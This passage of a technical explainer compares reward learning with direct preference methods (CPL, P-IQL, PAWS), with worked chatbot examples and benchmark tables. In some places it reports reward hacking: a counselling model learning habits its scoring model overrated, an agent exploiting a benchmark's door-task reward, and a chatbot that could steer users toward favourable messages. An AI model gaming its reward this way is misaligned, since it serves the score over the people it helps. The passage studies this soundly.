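| Hard | Worst | −4 | −5 | −3 |

Under the two readings of $g$, the averages are 3 and −2 for the easy question, and −1 and −2 for the hard question. After the subtraction, both readings give the same numbers and therefore the same training. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which an added constant doesn't change either.

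The numbers in the last column are also called advantages, but they measure each reply against the model's current average, not the best reply. They estimate $A^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the model in training. So even a developer who thinks of $g$ as a reward is training on a kind of advantage.

The prompt-dependent amount matters when scores are compared across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of these six replies as examples for further training. If $g$ is the reward, both come from the easy question, whereas the advantage would select the best reply to each question. The amounts that a fitted model happens to learn could lead to either selection or a different one.

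### Adding scores across turns

The amount also matters when someone adds scores over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to a user's opening message, each with a reward of 2. One leads the user to ask the easy question, to which the chatbot gives the middle reply. The other leads to the hard question, to which it gives the best reply. The conversation then ends. Without discounting, the totals are:

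| Score used for each reply | Conversation with the easy question | Conversation with the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 − 2 = −2 | −4 + 0 = −4 |
| Reward minus that of the best reply to the same message | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the first two rows, the conversation with the easy question is better by 2, as potential-based shaping guarantees. The other opening reply has an optimal advantage of −4 because a hard question follows it. The scores in the last row rank the conversations in the wrong order, even though they fit the choices as well as the true rewards do when a rater judges each reply by its reward.

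The choice between reward and advantage does no harm here if the learned function is exactly one or the other. But comparisons of replies to the same prompt determine either function only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. A chatbot trained on the total over a conversation could therefore learn to steer users towards messages for which that constant happens to be high. Turn-by-turn training avoids this because the chatbot can't influence the message it is answering.

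Knox and colleagues saw a benefit in training on whole conversations, because a model could then learn from long-term outcomes, but their own method for learning a reward was hard to apply to language models.

Baldo and colleagues tried the simpler option of averaging scores over turns. Their model acted as a counsellor and wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a second language model, which played the patient. A model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored each reply given the conversation so far, and training compared the average score with that of other conversations with the same opening. Because the scores are averaged, adding a constant to all of them makes no difference. If the added amount instead depends on the conversation so far, the amount for the shared opening cancels too, but the amounts for later messages don't, because by then the conversations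 have diverged.

Training on these averages went the same way as training on single replies. The scoring model's ratings kept rising, while results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, improved at first and then fell. Baldo and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns habits that the scoring model overrates. In the single-reply version, for example, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". When they added penalties for such habits, the benchmark results stayed high in the multi-turn version too. The penalties did not remove the prompt-dependent amounts, so those amounts probably did little harm in this experiment.

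### Whether raters look ahead

Knox and colleagues' defence of turn-by-turn training requires raters to weigh how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In the example of the broken program, a rater has to imagine how the user would answer the question and how much that answer would improve the next reply. The regret model also assumes that the chatbot would make the best use of the answer.

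Some evidence suggests that the scores used in practice don't account for effects this far ahead. Baldo and colleagues, citing work from 2024 and 2025, write that policies trained on next-turn rewards are known to favour the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation. Training on an accurate optimal advantage would not have this effect, because a reply that spoiled the rest of the conversation would score badly. The finding is therefore evidence against reading these scores as optimal advantages, but it doesn't show how the raters judged, because errors in the scores could also produce the effect.

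Comparisons of whole conversations would give more direct evidence, since raters could see the later turns. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset for language models with preferences over several steps. They had a method ready for one, which extends DPO to several turns by giving each conversation the score

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

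where $a_t$ is the chatbot's reply at turn $t$. As in CPL, this score has no arbitrary amounts to add up.

Collecting preferences in conversations has since become a standard topic, and the 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook has a section on multi-turn data. But "multi-turn" can describe either the prompt or what people compare. The scoring model that Baldo and colleagues used reads a whole conversation and then rates a single reply. Preferences between single replies are one-step comparisons, however long the preceding conversation, so they don't determine the prompt-dependent amount, and the rater has to imagine what comes next.

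A designer could test whether raters take later turns into account by showing one group two replies to the same message and another group several full conversations that continue from each reply. If the two groups' choices matched, the first group's preferences would already reflect the later turns, and training turn by turn would be justified. If the first group kept choosing the guess about the broken program while the second preferred the conversations that began with a question, $g$ would be closer to the reward of a single reply, and a discount factor of 0 would be a mistake.

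## Whether direct methods outperform learning a reward first

Developers can train a chatbot one reply at a time, but a robot needs many movements to finish a task. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated robots to test whether it works better to learn a reward and run reinforcement learning on it or to fit the policy directly to human preferences.

### The first tests of CPL

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 runs of 250 steps with random noise added to the movements. Success in the recorded runs varied by task, with 60% at opening a drawer but only 16% at pressing a button. They then cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps.

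The experiments used two kinds of dataset. The dense one has 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair. The sparse one has 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing once.

A program supplied the labels, preferring the segment with the lower regret. It computed regret with the shortcut formula, using a segment's rewards and the values of its first and last states. The values came from a second agent, which the experimenters had trained until it always succeeded. Other estimates, including one based on the successful agent's log-probabilities, should in theory give the same number, but in practice the estimates disagreed, and the shortcut worked best. To get good labels, the experimenters had to let the agent observe the goal, which Meta-World hides by default.

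CPL had three main competitors:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.
- Preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL) fits a score under the partial return model and then runs implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works from recorded data.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers often use on language models, also fits a score first but trains by acting in the environment. It needed 3.84 million extra steps, 24 times as many as the dense dataset contains.

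The table gives success rates in percent. The policy receives positions as numbers in the "states" rows and 64 by 64 pixel pictures in the "images" rows.

| Data | Method | Bin | Button | Door | Drawer | Plate | Sweep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, dense | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| | SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
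| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| States, sparse | PPO | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| | SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
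| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

CPL clearly learned something from the comparisons, since it succeeded 64% to 68% of the time. The recorded runs succeeded 44% of the time on average, and a policy that imitated only the best 10% of them, ranked by the true reward, succeeded 48% of the time.

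Contrastive Preference Learning's lead over P-IQL depends on the setting. It leads by about 10 points from states with dense comparisons, 5 from states with sparse ones, 3 from images with dense ones and half a point from images with sparse ones. In that last setting P-IQL did better on four of the six tasks, though mostly by margins within the error bars. Hejna and colleagues suspect that P-IQL gains from images because they randomly shifted the images during training, which improves value estimates and has no equivalent for numerical states.

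CPL was also smaller and faster to train. In the image experiments it had 2.1 million parameters against 9.6 million for P-IQL, which has to learn a reward, a $Q$-function, a value function and a policy. Training took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 on the same graphics card. The difference in time is partly due to the batch size. CPL's loss needs whole segments, so each training step processes 48 pairs of 64-step segments, or 6,144 images. Hejna and colleagues gave P-IQL batches of the same size, although it can learn from single steps. They list the memory that long segments require as a limitation of CPL.

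### What the gap measures

The labels follow the regret model by construction, so these results can't show whether people judge by regret. They also don't show that using $g$ as a reward is a mistake. As Hejna and colleagues point out, the score that P-IQL fits to such labels is an estimate of the optimal advantage. They expected P-IQL to do especially well here because of policy invariance.

So both methods had the right kind of information, and CPL's lead measures how much the extra stage hurts performance. P-IQL can make errors when fitting the score, estimating values from it and extracting a policy from those values, and each step has settings to tune.

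In one experiment, Hejna and colleagues fixed 5,000 segments and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except sliding the plate, while P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse. For opening a door, P-IQL's reward network fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per segment but ended with a loss of about 0.16 with 16. The experimenters had tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings throughout, so a larger or longer-trained reward network might have closed some of the gap. Hejna and colleagues fairly count the need for such tuning as a drawback of reward learning, but it is a practical drawback and gives little evidence about what $g$ is.

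Testing the regret model itself would require running the same methods on comparisons based on partial return. If CPL outperforms the other methods because its preference model is right, its lead should shrink or reverse on those comparisons, where that model is wrong.

The form of the policy gives another reason not to credit the theory. In the Meta-World experiments, the policy network outputs one movement for each state, with a fixed amount of random spread around it. Apart from constants, the log-probability of a recorded action is therefore the negative squared distance between that action and the network's output. The CPL loss then falls when the policy's movements are closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one. This is nearly the distance rule that An and colleagues had proposed without any model of regret.

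How the experimenters scored the methods also matters. They tested each policy at regular intervals, averaged the success rates over eight neighbouring tests and over several training runs, and reported the highest point on the resulting curve. They used the peak because CPL can overfit after a while, whereas P-IQL takes longer to reach its best. But finding the peak requires running the policy in the environment, which a designer with only recorded data may not be able to do.

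Success rates are also an imperfect measure of how well a method learns from its labels. Cho and colleagues used the same six tasks, with labels from a trained critic. Their method collected the highest return at opening a door but succeeded fairly rarely, and they concluded that an agent can exploit the benchmark's reward on that task. Labels computed from that reward would also favour the exploit, so a method could learn them perfectly and still have a poor success rate.

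### Comparisons made by people

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human comparisons of recorded robot behaviour from D4RL, a public collection of data for offline reinforcement learning. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons. CPL won on one dataset and lost clearly on another.

In these runs, CPL learned largely from a model of the raters. Hejna and colleagues took the code for direct preference-based policy optimization, a 2023 method from An and colleagues, and replaced its loss with the CPL loss. They kept the method's preference predictor and its settings. The method doesn't use a reward for each step, but it first trains this predictor to look at whole segments and estimate which one a person would prefer. The predictor then labels pairs from a large set of recordings that nobody has compared, and the policy learns from those labels.

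The worse result therefore has several possible explanations. The raters may not have judged by regret, the predictor may have learned their preferences inaccurately, or there may have been too few comparisons for a loss that improves most when each segment appears in many pairs. Human data of this size can show that a method works with real raters, but it can't show how they judge.

Inverse preference learning, Hejna and Sadigh's method from the same year, also trains an intermediate model, the $Q$-function. Of the three direct methods, only CPL trains nothing except the policy. The 2023 experiments on Meta-World didn't include the other two, and only later work compared all three on that benchmark.

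### Keeping the advantage but using it on whole segments

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) accept the regret model but think learning a score has a different problem. People compare whole segments, so fitting a score to their preferences constrains only segment totals. Reinforcement learning then uses the score of each step, which the comparisons may not determine.

Suppose the only comparison in the corridor is 1→2→3 against 3→2→1, and the fitted totals are correct, at 0 and −4. The true advantage of each step left is −2, but a fit that gives −4 to the step left from cell 3 and 0 to the step left from cell 2 has exactly the same loss. An agent that uses these scores to choose each step would find left and right tied in cell 2.

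PAWS, which stands for preference learning with advantage-weighted segments, avoids this by never using the score of a single step. The first stage fits $g$ to the comparisons in the usual way. The second imitates the recorded segments, giving each one a weight that depends on its total:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{\sigma} e^{G(\sigma)/\kappa} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a temperature. With $\kappa = 1$, the two corridor segments have weights of 1 and $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. In cell 2, the policy weights one step right by 1 and one step left by 0.018, so it goes right 98% of the time, regardless of how the fit divided the −4.

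This also protects PAWS from the arbitrary constant that stops an agent from finishing its task. Adding $c$ to every step multiplies the weight of every equal-length segment by the same factor, which doesn't change the best policy. The chessboard pattern doesn't change the best policy either, for the same reason.

PAWS has the weakness that it learns which moves to copy but not which to avoid. In cell 3 the only recorded move is left, so a policy stored as a table would go left every time, even though that move has a tiny weight. A neural network may carry over what it learned in other cells, but the PAWS loss doesn't require it to. CPL lowers the probability of the moves in the rejected segment, so its policy goes right more often in cell 3.

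If $\kappa$ is very high, all segments count equally and the policy imitates bad behaviour along with good, but if it is very low, a handful of segments determine the policy. Taranovic and colleagues chose $\kappa$ using the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is a segment's weight. Ten equal weights give 10, while the two corridor weights give about 1.04. They set this number to 10% of the data for the robot arm and 30% for walking robots.

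### Running the methods again in 2026

Taranovic and colleagues compared PAWS with CPL, inverse preference learning and several reward-learning methods on ten Meta-World tasks. Their data differed from the 2023 data. Four policies, ranging from poor to good, each supplied an equal share, to resemble human operators of different skill. A program generated only 50 or 500 comparisons, using the log-probabilities that the best of the four policies gave to each segment.

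These are average success rates over the ten tasks, in percent, from ten training runs per task:

| Method | What it learns besides the policy | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | Nothing | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | Nothing | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| CPL with a reference policy | A reference policy | 42.1 | 67.3 |
| Inverse preference learning | A $Q$-function and a value function | 45.7 | 59.8 |
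| P-IQL | A score, a $Q$-function and a value function | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | A score that takes the earlier steps into account, then values | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, simple network | A score | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS, Transformer | A score | 51.6 | 78.2 |

On this evidence, CPL no longer beats learning a reward first. With 500 comparisons, it did better than P-IQL on four tasks, worse on five and the same on one, though it had the best result of any method at pressing a button (87%) and opening a drawer (79%). With 50 comparisons, it did worse than imitating all the data. On four walking and running tasks with 500 comparisons, P-IQL collected more reward than CPL every time, and more than twice as much on one of them (947 against 446).

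This result counts against CPL more than it first appears to, because ranking segments by the best policy's log-probabilities is the preference model that CPL assumes. However, Hejna and colleagues found in 2023 that this way of labelling worked less well than the shortcut formula. The best of four policies is also only a substitute for the optimal one.

The number of comparisons probably explains much of the reversal. CPL did best in 2023 when every segment appeared in thousands of pairs, and with 500 scattered comparisons each segment appears in far fewer. The new tests also aren't neutral, because Taranovic and colleagues ran the other methods with settings that Hejna and colleagues had recommended for different data. For their own method, they used the setting that worked best in a test on three of the ten tasks, which was 10%.

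PAWS's lead is large with 500 comparisons but only a point or two with 50. In the walking and running tasks, one of its two versions always had the highest average return. The paper claims this for both versions, but on one task with 50 comparisons, for example, the simple-network version scored 810 while imitation scored 1,019.

A separate test supports the diagnosis behind PAWS. Taranovic and colleagues kept the fitted score and the weighted imitation but computed the weights from single steps instead of whole segments. With 500 comparisons, success fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and to 63% with the Transformer. In another test, they fitted the score on 64-step segments and then weighted pieces of that length or shorter. Success was 78.2% with 64-step pieces, 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

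This result depends on the data. Each recorded run came from one policy of a given skill, so the steps in a segment tended to be good or bad together, and using one weight for the whole segment lost little. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to do better if good and bad steps alternate within a segment, as they might with independent noise in each action. Hejna and colleagues' data combined both conditions, since it came from a half-trained policy with added noise.

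It is unclear whether the same diagnosis applies to language models. Taranovic and colleagues write that standard training fits a reward for each token from preferences between whole replies and so repeats the mismatch. Their description doesn't fit InstructGPT, whose training scored only whole replies.

### Ten raters and two tasks

Taranovic and colleagues also collected comparisons from ten people who weren't among the paper's authors. Each person compared 50 pairs of segments for pressing a button and 50 for opening a door. Each of the ten training runs used the answers of one person. These are the success rates in percent, with twice the standard error:

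| Method | Pressing a button | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 44.7 ± 2.4 | 73.6 ± 2.4 |
| CPL | 47.5 ± 7.4 | 55.6 ± 9.2 |
| Inverse preference learning | 47.8 ± 4.2 | 76.2 ± 3.3 |
| P-IQL | 53.2 ± 3.7 | 64.0 ± 3.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2 ± 5.6 | 76.9 ± 4.4 |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2 ± 5.6 | 86.0 ± 3.0 |
| PAWS, Transformer | 57.2 ± 5.6 | 82.2 ± 3.8 |

On the door task, CPL and P-IQL both did worse than imitation, which ignores the comparisons. Training on fifty answers from one person apparently hurt their performance. PAWS did better than imitation on both tasks, perhaps because it always stays close to the recordings. On the button task, the methods that learn a score differ too little to rank.

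The test is better evidence about robustness than about how the ten people judged. P-IQL and PAWS fit $g$ with the same formula but use it differently afterwards.

Taranovic and colleagues also tested direct preference-based policy optimization with 500 comparisons. It succeeded only 9% of the time at sweeping an object into place and 1% at inserting a peg. They left it out of their main results because it relies on a large set of unlabelled recordings, which their set-up didn't provide. Its failure shows how much the method depends on the labels its predictor normally adds to such recordings.

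### Where a reward is hard to learn or hard to use

The case for direct methods may be strongest where learning a reward first leaves more room for error. Gong and colleagues make this argument for safety. Errors in the learned reward and cost pass into the policy, and the constrained learning stage adds errors of its own. They think these errors are tolerable for a language model that answers one prompt at a time but build up over a long control task.

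The safety-constrained extension of CPL needs less feedback than a method that learns both reward and safety from comparisons. People don't have to say which of two segments is safer, and such comparisons are scarce and expensive to collect. The two kinds of feedback can conflict. For example, if people prefer a fast drive that they also mark as unsafe, the preference loss raises its score while the safety loss lowers it. The limit on the safety loss determines how much the preference can raise the score.

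Gong and colleagues tested the method on continuous control tasks with simulated and real human feedback. They report that it beat existing methods, including offline safe reinforcement learning methods that had the true reward and cost. Since those methods already had the true reward, a better reward estimate can't explain the gain over them. The gain must come either from skipping value estimation and constrained optimisation or from the comparisons, which can contain information about long-term consequences that a single-step reward lacks.

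*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* (2026) applies contrastive preference learning to recorded data that already includes rewards, though rarely. A value function fitted to a small amount of such data can overestimate states and actions that the data barely covers, and the policy then favors them. The method trains the policy contrastively, without a value function. It is motivated by the difficulty of estimating values from limited data, rather than by how people judge. P-IQL faces the same difficulty, even when the score it learns from preferences is accurate.
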